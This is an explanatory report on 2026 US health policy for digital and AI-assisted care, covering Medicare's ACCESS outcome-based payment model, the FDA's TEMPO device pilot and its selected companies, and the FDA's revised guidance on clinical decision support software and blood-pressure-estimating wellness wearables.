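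| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or artery disease caused by fatty deposits | Same for blood pressure and weight. With diabetes, HbA1c below 7.5% or down by one point. With abnormal cholesterol or artery disease, LDL below 100 (70 with artery disease) or down by 30 | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Pain in bones, joints or muscles for more than three months | Better questionnaire scores for function and the effects of pain; pain intensity up by no more than 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10 | $180 | None |
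| Behavioral health | Depression or anxiety | Depression score down by 5 points and anxiety score down by 4; a score that starts below 10 must stay there | $180 | $90 |

CMS tightened the blood pressure target after it opened applications. Its request for applications used a 10-point fall as the example, but the final terms require 15 points, so a patient who starts at 160 must reach 145. CMS describes a 15-point fall as the minimum clinically meaningful change and still regards a reading below 130 as the ultimate goal.

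A patient counts as a success only after meeting every target that applies. Suppose a woman begins with a systolic pressure of 160 and a body mass index of 33. A year later her pressure is 125 but her weight has not changed. She counts as a failure, even though her lower blood pressure has probably reduced her risk of stroke considerably.

### How the payment works

The annual amounts are the most a company can receive for each patient. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the other 20%, which a company may waive if it does so for everyone. In the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, the patient's share is $6 a month.

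Medicare pays its share in monthly installments of one-twelfth, but stops once it has paid half. It withholds the rest until the patient's 12 months are over. Twice a year, CMS then looks at all the company's patients whose 12 months ended in the previous half-year and calculates the percentage who met all their targets. The company gets its full payment if at least 50% did. Below that, the calculation is:

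**Payment = full amount × (percentage meeting all targets ÷ 50)**

The reduction cannot exceed half of the full amount.

Suppose a company enrolls 100 new patients with high blood pressure, none of them in rural areas, where CMS adds $15 per patient. The full amount is $36,000, of which Medicare owes $28,800 and the patients $7,200. Medicare pays $2,400 a month for six months, or $14,400 in total, and withholds the other $14,400. The final sum depends on how many patients meet all their targets:

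| Patients who meet all targets | Medicare pays after the year | Medicare's total | Total including patients' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | $14,400 | $28,800 | $36,000 |
| 40 | $8,640 | $23,040 | $30,240 |
| 25 or fewer | $0 | $14,400 | $21,600 |

Between 25 and 50 successes, each additional one is worth $576 to the company. Successes beyond 50 earn no bonus, so a company that expects to reach 50 has little immediate financial reason to work hard on the other 50 patients. It has more reason to do so in the longer term, because CMS says the threshold will rise with each year of participation, although the published terms hold it at 50% through 2027. CMS also plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were, and may expel companies that perform badly.

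A second reduction applies if too many patients start the same care elsewhere. For example, a patient whose back pain a company is already treating might go to another provider for a new physical therapy evaluation. The company avoids this reduction if at least 90% of its patients get no such duplicate care. If only 80 of the 100 patients met that condition, the company would earn 80/90 of the full amount and lose $3,200 of Medicare's share. This reduction cannot exceed 25%, and if both reductions apply, CMS uses only the larger one. The other provider still gets its usual fee.

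The company cannot bill Medicare separately for other services to these patients during the year. It also bears the risk of patients losing interest, because those who quit or stop responding stay in the calculation and normally count as failures.

Some patients will meet the blood pressure target without effective treatment. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so people who join after an unusually high reading will tend to have a lower one later. The payment formula does not adjust for this. A company can also submit its final reading up to 90 days before the year ends, and the patient still counts as meeting the target if their blood pressure rises afterward. CMS will, however, use later readings for monitoring and audits.

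The control group should help show whether ACCESS as a whole works. CMS plans to compare costs, use of care and health outcomes with Medicare claims, surveys and other data. Claims record hospital stays and spending well but usually lack blood pressure readings, so the comparison may be weaker on the measures that determine payment.

### What clinicians must do and what software may do alone

CMS expects some participants to rely mainly on software. Its request for applications describes programs that "deliver treatment directly, under the oversight of a clinician," as well as services in which clinicians do most of the work with digital tools. One example is a group of clinicians overseeing an FDA-cleared app for cognitive behavioral therapy.

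Each company must appoint a Medicare-enrolled physician as medical director. The director helps write the clinical policies and a safety plan, monitors patients' results, checks the data and is responsible for the quality of care. Any physician or other practitioner who treats patients or supervises treatment must also be enrolled in Medicare and hold the necessary state license. If a patient needs care that the company can't provide, the company must refer them to a suitable clinician.

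The medical director's listed duties cover the whole service and don't include reviewing each decision. CMS also sets no minimum number of appointments. A company must monitor patients and stay in touch with them, but the payment terms do "not require a specific type or intensity of encounter" beyond what is clinically appropriate. One physician could in principle oversee software that treats thousands of people, if this met professional standards and state law.

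ACCESS does not authorize AI to practice medicine without supervision. Software could coach patients on diet and exercise mostly without a clinician, but changing the dose of a blood pressure drug would still require a licensed prescriber unless a state had made an exception like Utah's. Software that qualifies as a medical device must also meet the FDA's requirements. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, some devices without premarket authorization can enter ACCESS through enforcement discretion under TEMPO, the FDA's pilot for digital health devices.

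At a CMS event on September 15, 2026, Abe Sutton, the Innovation Center's director, described a service that combined software and people (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). During a technology-enabled wellness check between appointments, a woman in her seventies mentioned that she had not measured her blood pressure. She took a reading during the call, which triggered an alert to her nurses. They restarted her medication and followed up until her blood pressure was normal.

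With the patient's consent, the company must try to send the patient's regular doctor an update when care begins, when it ends and when the patient needs to move to another clinician. Medicare pays the doctor about $30 for reviewing an update and recording any action, at most once every four months, and about $10 more for helping the patient get started. These payments can total about $100 in the first year, more than half of what a company can earn for treating depression.

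American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* warns that the review fee may still not cover the extra administrative work. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the trade group for independent pharmacies, presents the fee as an opportunity, telling members that three patient engagements a year could earn them $100 per patient.

### Who has joined

By April 23, 2026, CMS (2026) had accepted more than 150 organizations, most of which had never served Medicare patients. It also extended the deadline for the first group from April 1 to May 15. Later published totals vary. O'Reilly, in *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, reported nearly 200 participants, while Payerchin reported in September that 160 had been accepted for the launch.

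Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* lists Doctronic among the first participants, along with the insurer Devoted Health, the accountable care company Aledade and the device makers Withings and Whoop. O'Reilly adds Headspace, Noom and Weight Watchers. Acceptance lets a company bill Medicare but does not approve any particular use of AI. Fierce Healthcare also reported that many of the larger digital health companies were missing from the list and that the payment rates were below what companies could earn under current billing.

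Private insurers may extend the approach beyond Original Medicare. In February 2026, CMS announced that health plans covering about 165 million people had pledged to adopt similar payments, according to Manatt's *From Pledge to Practice*. If they follow through, companies could spread the cost of their software over far more patients. Under the pledge, each plan works out its own payments.

CMS will expand ACCESS in spring 2027 to cover heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorders and tobacco cessation, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). In *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*, CMS gives the start date as April 1 and says patients with chronic pain will also be able to continue after their first year. NCPA reported that Medicare patients began receiving letters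 about the program in November 2026.

The agency made these decisions before it could know whether ACCESS works. The first patients will complete their 12 months in July 2027. Companies can submit final results for the pain and mental health tracks from early January 2027, and for the other two tracks from early April. CMS should already have some of the quarterly readings companies must send, but it does not plan to publish results for individual companies until winter 2028.

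### Low rates and pressure to automate

The most common complaint is that ACCESS pays too little. Axios (2026) reported that digital health insiders were "underwhelmed" when CMS released the rates in February. Manatt called the rates far below the market price for these services. The strategy firm Capstone warned that some participants could lose money, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Low pay rates for Medicare's ACCESS model will pressure digital health margins*. Capstone thought large companies such as Omada Health and Hinge Health might still benefit if referrals brought them enough patients.

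The first-year rate for high blood pressure works out to $30 a month. If a nurse's time costs a company $60 an hour, that covers half an hour of nursing a month, with nothing left for the blood pressure cuff, the software or finding patients. If the company waives the patient's share, it has $24 a month. Medicare also stops paying halfway through the year, so a young company needs enough cash to keep treating people while it waits for the rest of the money.

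CMS defends the low rates by arguing that each additional message or check costs little once a company has built its technology. At the September event, Sutton said the rates require efficient use of technology. Rock Health, which follows the digital health industry, says that CMS reportedly studied the business models of about 100 companies and that the resulting rates favor automation over heavy use of clinicians.

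ACCESS does not require companies to use AI, but a company that depends on frequent conversations with nurses or doctors will struggle to cover its costs. This financial pressure may be the program's largest effect on AI in medicine. It could make care cheaper and let companies reach people who rarely see a doctor, but it could also lead them to cut the clinical supervision that CMS relies on to keep patients safe. Rebernik reported in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that experts were enthusiastic about the program's ambition but worried about patient safety and whether providers would stay in the program.

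Traditional practices may also find it hard to compete if they lack the data systems to report results. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is increasing providers' financial risk faster than many can build the data systems they need. ACCESS requires practices to report measurements electronically and on time for every patient, and a missing final reading counts as a failure even if the patient has recovered.

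### Easy patients and narrow measures

Paying for results gives companies a reason to seek patients who are likely to succeed. CMS tried to limit this by setting targets relative to each patient's starting point, so a person with a blood pressure of 180 does not have to reach 130. It also lets companies earn full payment even if half their patients miss their targets. Companies can propose medical reasons for excluding some patients, subject to approval, but cannot exclude an entire condition.

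These rules account better for the severity of one condition than for the number of conditions a patient has. If a patient has an independent 70% chance of meeting each of three targets, for blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, the chance of meeting all three is only 34%. A patient with only high blood pressure is much more likely to succeed and brings in the same $360. A company can advertise directly to patients, so it could look for people with one condition who are comfortable using a phone app.

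Under the request for applications, a company in either of the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks normally receives the lower rate for a new patient who already meets every target, but it receives the full first-year rate if another clinician referred the patient. The company can therefore earn as much for keeping that patient stable as for helping someone whose blood pressure is dangerously high.

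Soon after the announcement, the American Academy of Family Physicians published *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model*, in which its vice president David Tully asked for clarity about the program's methods and said patients should keep strong relationships with their usual primary care providers. The updates and review fees partly address the concern about primary care relationships. CMS now lists the academy among the societies that support its efforts.

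Critics also object to what CMS measures. Techysurgeon argues that the agency should have included a track for bone health. In the existing tracks, a company treating kidney disease only has to submit kidney test results at the start and does not have to slow the disease. CMS says that kidney disease progresses too differently from person to person and that experts have not agreed on a suitable target. For depression and anxiety, CMS first planned to require a questionnaire on daily functioning but has made it optional while it gathers data for a possible target.

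Most targets in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks are for risk factors, such as high cholesterol, rather than the illnesses they can lead to. These targets are practical because risk factors can change within a year, while showing that a program prevents heart attacks might take many years and many patients. But the targets can miss harm from treatment. If a 78-year-old's blood pressure falls from 145 to 125 on a new drug, she meets the target even if the drug makes her dizzy and she breaks a hip. CMS says it will check claims and clinical data for signs of overtreatment and can remove companies that persist in it.

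## The FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices, from December 2025

A company that joins ACCESS may still need FDA authorization before it can legally use its software on the patients it enrolls. The FDA generally expects makers to get authorization for any program they claim will lower blood pressure or relieve depression. A week after Medicare announced ACCESS, the agency offered some companies a way to start sooner. In its December 8 notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA invited makers of lower-risk devices to request enforcement discretion while they serve ACCESS patients and collect data on the results.

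### The evidence problem

A maker that wants to claim its device improves patients' health must show the FDA evidence, but it normally can't sell the device for that purpose while gathering that evidence. It usually runs a clinical study under the FDA's rules for investigational devices. An ethics board must approve the study, participants must give informed consent, and the company may charge only enough to recover its costs. A small software company may have to pay staff for a year or more before it can earn anything from the claim it is testing. The volunteers may also be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than the people who will use the product.

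TEMPO lets a manufacturer sell a device first and then gather evidence, which the FDA calls real-world data, from its use in ordinary care. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), notes that a company could charge for a device that would otherwise count as investigational. The firm adds that the FDA had released few details at that stage.

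### Who can apply and which rules the FDA may set aside

The pilot covers the same conditions as the four original ACCESS tracks. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers for each track, or roughly 40 in all, and wants a mix of company sizes and levels of experience. A device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present "a potential for serious risk" to patients. It can use AI and can run on an ordinary phone or watch. A device the FDA has already authorized for another use is eligible if its maker wants to add a claim about patients' health.

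Makers must be based in the United States so that the FDA can inspect them and see their records. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, a company meets this requirement if it has a US legal entity and tax number and keeps its device records at a registered US facility. On the same page, the FDA advises companies with an unfinished concept to wait until the product is nearly ready for use.

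The FDA decides separately for each device which requirements it will not enforce.

| Requirement | What it normally involves | Position under TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket authorization | FDA review of evidence before sale | The FDA may choose not to enforce it |
| Investigational device rules | Controls on studies of unauthorized devices, including limits on charging | The FDA may choose not to enforce them |
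| Research protections | Informed consent and review by an ethics board | The FDA may choose not to enforce them |
| Quality management | Documented control of design, production and complaints | A maker may ask for some relief, but the FDA generally expects it to comply |
| Registration and listing | Telling the FDA who makes the device and what it is | The FDA generally expects every maker to comply |

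The possible loss of research consent is the most surprising item, since the FDA is using these patients' results to learn whether the devices work. Medicare fills part of the gap by requiring ACCESS providers that use a TEMPO device to obtain enhanced consent from their patients, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* (2025). However, no ethics board has to be involved if the FDA waives that requirement.

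In return, the maker must collect data on the device's intended use, share them with the FDA during the pilot, and later apply for authorization. The FDA can also require warnings on the label and ask the maker to keep certain records.

### Why the pilot depends on ACCESS

The FDA's relief applies only when an ACCESS participant uses the device in care that the program is expected to cover. The device's maker can be that participant or supply the device to one. If the maker offers the same device for the same purpose to a privately insured patient, the usual rules apply.

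This restriction limits how many people use an unproven device and puts them under the care of an organization that Medicare can remove. It also makes data collection easier, because ACCESS already requires measurements at the start and end of treatment. The link to ACCESS also gives the company a source of income while it gathers evidence for the FDA.

Good results in mostly older Medicare patients would not show that a device works equally well for a 35-year-old, and the ACCESS control group is not designed to test individual devices. A maker that also participates in ACCESS has a conflict of interest, because good results can both raise its Medicare payments and strengthen its application to the FDA. The FDA has told makers they may also need data from other sources.

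### An invented back-pain app

Suppose an Ohio company has built BackSteps, an app that uses a phone camera to track patients' exercises and adjusts the next day's program. The FDA has cleared the app to measure how far a joint bends. The company now wants to claim that the app reduces chronic back pain in patients under a clinician's care.

The company starts by emailing the FDA a statement of interest that identifies the maker and the device, gives the earlier clearance, and describes the new claim. In the statement, the company also asks the FDA to say which requirements it does not intend to enforce. The FDA doesn't require safety data at this point. It began accepting statements on January 2, 2026, and has set no closing date.

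If the FDA is interested, it asks the company for more information. The company describes BackSteps and its quality system, and submits a small published study and tests of the camera's accuracy. The FDA wants data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed. The data should also support "a reasonable expectation" that the device could help patients, but the FDA does not ask for proof of benefit. The company also proposes a safety plan. If a patient reports new leg weakness or loss of bladder control, which can be signs of a trapped nerve, the app stops the exercises and alerts a clinician.

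The company must also propose performance goals, a statistical plan, a schedule for its later application, and a timetable for interim reports, perhaps every six months. Its goal is that at least half of patients report meaningful improvement in function after a year. The FDA accepts the proposal and sends a statement describing the relief and its conditions. A physical therapy group in ACCESS can now use BackSteps to treat back pain.

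Over the next year, 400 patients start the program. The company's interim reports cover injuries, newly discovered risks and progress toward the application. The company can also hold a "sprint" discussion with the FDA, which aims to settle one question within a fixed period, such as 45 days. It uses one to ask whether it needs a comparison group.

At the end of the year, 240 patients complete the final questionnaire, and 150 of them have improved. That is 62.5% of those who answered but only 37.5% of the 400 who started. BackSteps has met its goal only if dropouts are excluded, so the statistical plan should specify in advance whether to count them.

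The company then applies for authorization. It can file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), if a similar device is already on sale, or a De Novo request if BackSteps is a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA might authorize the claim, refuse it, or ask for a controlled trial because back pain often eases without treatment. Taking part in TEMPO does not guarantee authorization.

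The FDA has explained how a company enters the pilot much more clearly than how it leaves. In the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a training module for makers, an official explained that the relief is limited and not meant to replace authorization in the long term. But neither the module nor the December notice gives an end date for the pilot, a general deadline for applications, or a procedure for moving patients to other care if an application fails. If the FDA withdrew its relief from BackSteps, the company would have to stop selling it for back pain, and the therapy group would need another treatment for anyone still using it.

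### The companies selected

On July 22, 2026, more than two weeks after ACCESS began, the FDA (2026) announced the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom as the first participant. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. None of the four devices treats chronic pain. The FDA does not appear to have named any other participants by early December, which would leave about nine-tenths of the expected places empty.

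| Company and device | Intended use | Patients who should not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom, Glucose Health Program | Uses glucose readings and AI to guide patients and help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes; may improve blood sugar in prediabetes | None listed |
| Cadence, HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs in adults with stage 2 hypertension | People with heart failure or active cancer, on dialysis, or pregnant |
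| Limbic, Unpacked | Provides cognitive behavioral therapy for depression or anxiety through phone calls with an AI voice agent | People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, and frail people over 80 |
| SonderMind, Adjunctive Care Application | Adds a phone app to therapy or medication for moderate depression or anxiety in adults aged 22 and over | People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder |

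Cadence's software, HypertensionOS, comes closest to the work Utah gave Doctronic, and it goes beyond renewals. MedTech Dive reported that it can carry out routine steps in starting blood pressure drugs and adjusting their doses, but it does so for clinicians with prescribing authority and within preset limits.

In a review of past data on more than 23,000 people using Cadence's software, systolic blood pressure fell by an average of 7 points and diastolic by 5 after 30 weeks. The result is encouraging, but a review of past data cannot easily separate the software's effect from that of other treatment or from the tendency of high readings to fall over time. The average systolic drop is also less than half the 15 points that ACCESS accepts as success for patients who stay at 130 or above.

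Limbic has published the most evidence. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, describes a randomized study with 227 volunteers. Each had one session with a human therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the language models alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

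The volunteers had concerns such as worry or low mood but did not report a risk of self-harm. Nobody tested whether they recovered. The study is good evidence that the system can conduct a competent session, but much weaker evidence that a course of calls will relieve depression in a 75-year-old.

Limbic's safeguards also depend partly on software. One component looks for signs that a patient may be suicidal or may abuse someone else. It scored 0.69 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of risky messages it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. If those two shares were equal, it would miss 31 of every 100 risky messages. A detector that catches 95% of them but raises almost as many false alarms as correct alerts could get the same score, yet it would be far better for patients' safety.

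Clinicians employed by Limbic's own medical group oversee every patient. They review sessions, receive alerts during calls and can take over treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. But Limbic is waiving the patient's share, so ACCESS pays it at most $144 per patient in the first year outside rural areas. If a clinician cost $60 an hour, the full $144 would buy 2.4 hours of supervision per patient, about the length of seven of Limbic's 20-minute sessions. The clinicians will probably have to rely on the software to identify which patients need attention.

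### Treatment before proof

The main objection to TEMPO is that patients are treated with devices that haven't been shown to work. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) page states that the agency has not yet evaluated the selected devices' effectiveness for their uses in the pilot. Even if an ineffective program causes no direct injury, a patient may lose time on it, and a delay of several months can matter for someone with depression or very high blood pressure.

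The pilot is also in tension with the FDA's recent warnings about blood pressure products. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) notes that the agency sent the wearable maker Whoop a warning letter and argued that, without clearance, nobody could be assured such products were safe and effective. TEMPO differs in that the FDA examines each device before admitting it and a clinician supervises its use, but the agency now accepts those safeguards in place of the full review it had insisted on.

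The FDA says it will admit only devices without a potential for serious risk and will monitor them closely. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *Staying on TEMPO*, the agency has not explained where serious risk begins or how much prior evidence a maker needs. Its choices suggest that it judges risk partly by how a device is supervised and which patients are excluded. A device that led to too high a dose of a blood pressure drug could cause fainting or kidney injury, and a therapy program that missed a suicidal patient could contribute to a death. Neither would seem low-risk if it worked unsupervised and accepted every patient.

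*FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026) cites unnamed critics who complain that the companies largely set their own safety limits. The complaint is partly fair. Makers propose the intended use, safety plan and performance goals, but the FDA can reject a proposal or add conditions. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the FDA has been, because it publishes each device's intended use and exclusions but has not promised to publish the evidence it reviewed or the interim reports.

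Those reports should reveal common problems sooner than a single application at the end would. Rare problems could still go undetected if few patients use a device, as in the early phases of Utah's pilot.

The FDA may extend this trade-off beyond the pilot. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, according to Reuter's *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (2026). Innolitics reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. MedTech Dive reported that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health care.

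## The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support software and wearables

TEMPO exempts devices only after the FDA has examined each one. On January 6, 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, the agency also relaxed its policy for two large groups of products, most of which it will never examine. One new document covers decision support software, which gives recommendations about a patient's care. The other covers general wellness products, the low-risk gadgets and apps for healthy living that the FDA leaves alone. These can now include wristbands that estimate blood pressure.

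Both documents are guidance, which explains how the FDA reads the law and when it intends to enforce it but does not bind the agency or companies. They replaced versions from September 2022 and September 2019. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Mondaq reported that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the same day, but the new decision support guidance still lists a document of that name among the policies the FDA intends to follow.

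### What Makary said at CES

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the changes at CES, the consumer electronics trade show. In a video from the show, he spoke of "an AI revolution" and promised more innovation with AI and medical devices, according to MeriTalk. OncoDaily's *What the FDA's New Guidance Signals* quotes him as wanting regulators to "get out of the way" where oversight is not warranted. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he also said the FDA was working on a "new regulatory framework for AI."

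The guidance documents are narrower than the speeches. The decision support guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one method that might be behind a recommendation, and the wellness guidance doesn't mention it. In an interview described in Haynes Boone's *The FDA Opens a Wider Door for Wellness Wearables* (2026), Makary indicated that a device that simply provides information could go without FDA regulation, but the FDA did not write that into the guidance. An ordinary blood pressure cuff only provides information, and the wellness guidance lists it as a product that stays regulated. Software that tells a doctor what a brain scan shows also stays regulated.

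The law firm Covington (2026) saw no fundamental deregulatory shift in the decision support guidance, since the FDA kept many of its existing policies. But Medmarc, which insures device makers, wrote in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* that the rewrite "significantly relaxes" the requirements. Both descriptions are defensible. The FDA barely changed its view of which software the law excludes from regulation, but it promised not to enforce its requirements for a good deal of software that the law does not exclude.

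### The four criteria for decision support software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program must meet all four criteria. The table lists each criterion with the FDA's 2022 and current readings of it. The 2022 wording comes from Gonzalez and Newberger's comparison, and the current wording from the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

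| Criterion in the law | The FDA's reading in 2022 | The FDA's reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs:** the software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system | Single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum | Much the same, but occasional readings, such as vital signs taken at a visit, generally do not form a pattern |
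| **Information:** it displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines | The information must be of a kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Less commonly discussed information can qualify if accepted sources support its relevance |
| **Recommendations:** it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A single specific answer, or a risk score for a specific disease, makes the software a device | A specific answer or directive still makes it a device, but the FDA will not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
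| **Independent review:** it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Developers should disclose inputs and methods in detail | A summary suited to the user is enough, with the most relevant information first |

The change for single recommendations matters most. Under the FDA's 2022 interpretation, a program could avoid regulation if it offered a doctor five drugs, but not if it named the only suitable one. Developers therefore had a reason to add poor alternatives to a good answer. The FDA has now removed that incentive, at least where there is only one good answer.

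The FDA used enforcement discretion for software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails the recommendations criterion and is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear why the FDA had not read the criterion more broadly. For developers, the immediate result is the same as under the statutory exclusion, but it is less secure because only Congress can repeal the exclusion.

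The FDA treated risk scores the same way. Its examples include a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would still regulate that program if it also used genetic variants of unproven relevance.

On January 29, the FDA reissued the decision support guidance to delete a reference to time-critical decisions that was inconsistent with the January 6 revision. The correction did not exempt urgent alarms.

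### A drug suggestion, an image and an alarm

The FDA will no longer regulate a program that considers a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics and recommends one antibiotic to the doctor, provided the doctor can see the reasons for the choice. The guidance uses a nearly identical example. The FDA would regulate the program if it also analyzed spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose the infection, because it would then be interpreting a signal. The FDA would also regulate the program if it advised the patient instead of the doctor, which is relevant to systems like Doctronic's.

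The antibiotic example fits the FDA's rule poorly. The agency's discretion applies only when one option is clinically appropriate, but doctors can often choose between several antibiotics. For an otherwise healthy adult with pneumonia, US guidelines accept both amoxicillin and doxycycline, so a program that named only amoxicillin might fall outside the policy. A cautious developer would list both drugs, which satisfies the recommendations criterion without relying on discretion.

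A program that examines a photograph of a mole and ranks the likely diagnoses for a dermatologist is a device because it analyzes a medical image, even though it leaves the decision to the doctor. An ordinary phone picture counts too, because the FDA treats any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image.

The FDA treats software differently if a person interprets the image first. When a radiologist has written up the findings of a scan, software can turn them into a summary with a specific diagnosis, and the FDA will not enforce its rules if the software relies on accepted sources and a professional reviews and finalizes the result. The diagnosis might be the same in both cases, but here a trained person has looked at the scan and could notice if the software's conclusion does not match it.

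A time-critical alarm counts as a device for another reason. Suppose a hospital program searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts a nurse. Even if it uses only ordinary test results and vital signs, the FDA regards it as a device because it delivers a specific diagnostic output and the nurse has too little time to check the basis for it. The agency points to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. People may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alarm sounded, and both errors are more likely when a decision is urgent.

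Gonzalez and Newberger note that developers cannot tell from the FDA's guidance which prediction period would require review. The agency does not plan to regulate the program that estimates future heart risk, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within 24 hours. It accepts estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Yet it regulates software that uses daily readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care, and that example gives no time frame.

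### When a blood pressure wristband counts as a wellness product

To qualify under the wellness policy, a product has always had to be intended only for general wellness and pose a low risk to safety. Sleep trackers and relaxation apps could easily meet both conditions, but products that estimate blood pressure had much more trouble. According to The Daily Upside, Makary said at CES that the FDA had allowed wellness products to show some measurements, such as pulse rate, "but not others," and that this had not always made sense to outsiders.

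Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or the variation between heartbeats if it meets six conditions:

- It does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
- Its technology poses no safety risk that would call for specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device the FDA has authorized.
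- It makes no claim and gives no output that prompts or guides a specific medical action.
- Testing by the maker, published research or similar evidence supports any values that resemble those used in medicine.

One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess the wearer's activity and recovery. It shines light into the skin and infers blood pressure from the pulse signal in the reflected light. The wristband qualifies if the maker has validated the blood pressure values, but any suggestion that doctors could use those values would disqualify it.

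| A wellness product may | The FDA's device rules apply again if the product or its marketing |
|---|---|
| Show blood pressure values, ranges and trends | Includes diagnostic thresholds or refers to a specific disease |
| Relate the readings to sleep, stress, exercise or recovery | Gives treatment guidance, such as when to change a drug dose |
| Mention that a medical evaluation may help when readings are outside the wellness range | Calls a reading abnormal, or recommends a specific medical action |
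| Claim to support a healthy lifestyle | Claims clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality, or offers to replace an authorized device |

The same document allows claims that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, so the FDA's ban on naming diseases cannot be total. It presumably applies to statements about what the readings mean.

The policy on notifications is stranger. If a woman's wristband repeatedly estimates her blood pressure at 165 over 100, it may display a suggestion that she see a professional, but not a message that the reading is high. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. They also note that the FDA allows validated clinical values but bars clinical thresholds, so each company must invent a "wellness" range distinct from the medical one. Two wristbands could then respond differently to the same blood pressure.

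The Daily Upside noted that in 2024 the FDA warned consumers not to use watches and rings that claim to measure blood sugar without piercing the skin. Such a device can now qualify as a wellness product if its readings are validated, which makes the validation requirement especially important. A sensor with tiny needles cannot qualify, even if its readings are more accurate, because it pierces the skin.

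### The dispute with Whoop

The FDA had taken nearly the opposite position on blood pressure six months earlier. In 2025, Whoop added Blood Pressure Insights to its fitness wristband. According to The FDA Group, the wearer logs a reading from an ordinary cuff, and the software then produces a daily estimate from data the band collects overnight. Whoop said in a disclaimer that the feature was not a medical device and could not diagnose or manage a condition.

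The company met FDA officials twice in May 2025 and sent a written defense in June. It argued that the feature encouraged a healthy lifestyle and so fell under a different part of the Cures Act, one that excludes software unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also told the agency it would keep selling the feature. On July 14, the FDA sent a warning letter threatening seizure, an injunction or fines. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) recounts that only weeks earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables, and that Whoop was one of the brands in question.

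The FDA made three arguments in its letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). First, it said that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. Second, it found support for this in Whoop's presentation, including a colored gauge showing a target range and a promise of "medical-grade" insights, and in evidence that some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Third, it argued that the feature was not low-risk, because someone with high blood pressure who got falsely low readings might feel reassured and dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves. Untreated, that person could have a stroke or heart attack without having noticed a symptom.

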